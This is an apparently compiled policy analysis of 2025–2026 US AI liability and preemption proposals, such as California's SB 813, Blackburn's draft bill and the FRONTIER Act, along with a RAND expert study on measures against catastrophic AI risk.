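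SB 813 would have required more of developers in exchange for legal protection. The original bill, by California state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, its developer could have used the certificate as a defense in court. An outside check could do more to prevent a catastrophe than a published document, if the certifier tested for the right dangers.

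Victims would have lost much of their power to sue, and private certifiers would have gained some of the power juries have now. Certifiers competing for developers' business would also have had a reason to be lenient, like the vehicle testing stations that passed more cars when they had more rivals. A safer version would treat the certificate only as evidence of care and cancel it if the developer later discovered a danger and hid it. California's newer laws on auditor standards and registration could make certificates more trustworthy, but that alone would not justify letting certificates block lawsuits.

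### Blackburn's everything bill

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would increase developers' liability. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), people could sue under negligence, strict liability or warranty law for physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part in federal safety evaluations or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Training on copyrighted works would no longer count as fair use. The National AI Research Resource would provide some free or subsidized computing.

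Developers would give up a lot under the bill and get very little relief from state laws in return. The bill would override some conflicting state laws, but it preserves common law and other generally applicable state laws, and parts of it let states set stronger protections. Barnes & Thornburg therefore advises companies not to assume they could abandon their state compliance programs.

If passed, the draft would probably serve both aims better than the RISE Act, because it would allow more lawsuits and require testing without removing many state protections. It would also require annual audits of high-risk systems for political bias, which would not help prevent a catastrophe and could give officials more influence over models' outputs.

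The draft's breadth also makes it hard to pass, since anyone who opposes one part has a reason to reject the whole. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes that the draft faces significant political hurdles. Blackburn released it in March, and the main negotiations have since moved to other bills.

### What would Congress give for overriding the states?

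Technology companies want Congress to preempt state laws, which means replacing them with one national standard. This would save money, especially for small developers that operate in many states. But states could not correct a weak national law, and companies would have only one legislature to lobby.

Attempts to preempt state AI laws failed twice in 2025, first in a budget bill and then in the annual defense bill, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports that the White House was then willing to support laws on children's online safety, age verification and digital replicas of people in exchange for preemption. Those laws might restrain technology companies in other ways, but they wouldn't replace the protection against catastrophe that would be lost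 if the deal overrode SB 53.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a trade closer to frontier AI. Their draft of the Great American AI Act would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the largest labs twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project as saying that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

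The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would override less state law than the June draft. Lori Trahan's office says the bill overrides state law only on the catastrophic risks it covers, leaving states free to regulate child safety, privacy and consumer protection. This change won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to that draft.

The bill is also much tougher than SB 53. According to Steptoe's summary, a violation could cost up to $1 million a day, so one that lasted 90 days could cost $90 million, compared with a total of $1 million under SB 53. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90. Ignoring the rules on such risks could cost $10 million a day.

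Both aims would benefit if the secretary used these powers well, but the timing is a serious weakness. ARI points out that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the federal audit market would take years to set up. Depending on how courts read the bill, companies could be free of Illinois's annual audits before the federal ones were ready. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state rules in force until enough licensed auditors were available.

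ARI also objects that the override has no expiry date and that developers would make the first decision about whether to release a dangerous model. Trahan published a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The final terms may therefore differ.

The Senate draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. If the government blocked a model, the company could challenge the decision in federal court, Stan reports. If victims could sue developers for violating the design duty, courts would gain a clear standard of care. But if only the commerce secretary could enforce it, companies might escape punishment by staying on good terms with the administration.

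The talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. That leaves very little time before the Congress ends.

### Exemptions from antitrust law

Antitrust law can also hinder other measures. The bipartisan Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced in 2026, would let companies share information about AI security risks. According to Steptoe, companies could also agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, as long as they did so solely to reduce those risks and gave written notice first.

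This would remove much of the legal risk of pausing after a failed test. It mentions limits on releasing models, so it might not protect an agreement to slow training. Written notice is also a weaker safeguard than prior approval, since officials might discover only later that the companies had used the pause to protect their profits.

The Protect Working Musicians Act would give musicians, the weaker side, an antitrust exemption so that they could bargain together with AI companies. Without the exemption, those who jointly refused to license their songs to an AI company could face an antitrust claim. The bill would reduce corporate power but probably have no effect on catastrophic risk.

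### What 24 experts thought would work

In a study by the research institute RAND, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of measures that might lead developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The study used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer questions over several rounds so that they can reconsider their answers. The three rounds took place online in January and February 2025.

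The experts rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and became more doubtful about feasibility as the study went on. They gave their highest ratings to incentives to find and disclose risks and to voluntary safety standards, and their lowest to mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

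A panel of 24 can't represent the field, and an "uncertain" rating can mean everyone was lukewarm or the experts were sharply divided. Judging each category separately also misses combinations, such as an audit that makes insurance possible. The study is also old for this subject. Since then, Illinois has made audits mandatory and the federal government has forced Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily. Heavy-handed measures were more feasible than the panel expected, although Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive law.

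A larger Delphi study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to doubt voluntary standards. Its 272 experts ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe AI risks. They did not assess remedies, but if competition is that dangerous, a company may gain an advantage by ignoring a voluntary standard that its rivals follow.

RAND's panel did not score the measures' effects on corporate power. Including them would probably change the ranking:

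| Measure | RAND panel's view | Likely effect on corporate power |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Most promising | Lower if outsiders get useful information, but higher if the reward is immunity |
| Voluntary safety standards | Most promising | Little change, because companies can weaken or ignore them |
| Mandatory audits | Least promising | Lower if the auditors are independent |
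| Mandatory safety standards | Least promising | Lower for large companies, unless the cost drives out their rivals |
| Government restrictions on particular actors | Least promising | Lower for the restricted companies, but higher for any that gain protection from rivals |

Mandatory audits would probably rise the most, and voluntary standards would probably fall the most. Disclosure incentives could stay near the top if they didn't take away victims' right to sue.

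Feasibility ratings also partly reflect companies' existing power. If experts expect the industry to block an audit law, they will rate it infeasible, and a voluntary standard that companies like will look better by comparison. These ratings help predict what will pass, but they can make a measure look less promising because it would restrain powerful companies.

Romanosky and colleagues suggest that well-designed disclosure programs and legal safe harbors for researchers could help soon. A researcher who found a way around a model's safeguards could then report it without fearing a lawsuit from the developer. Unlike the RISE Act, these measures would protect the researcher and leave the developer liable for harm the model causes.
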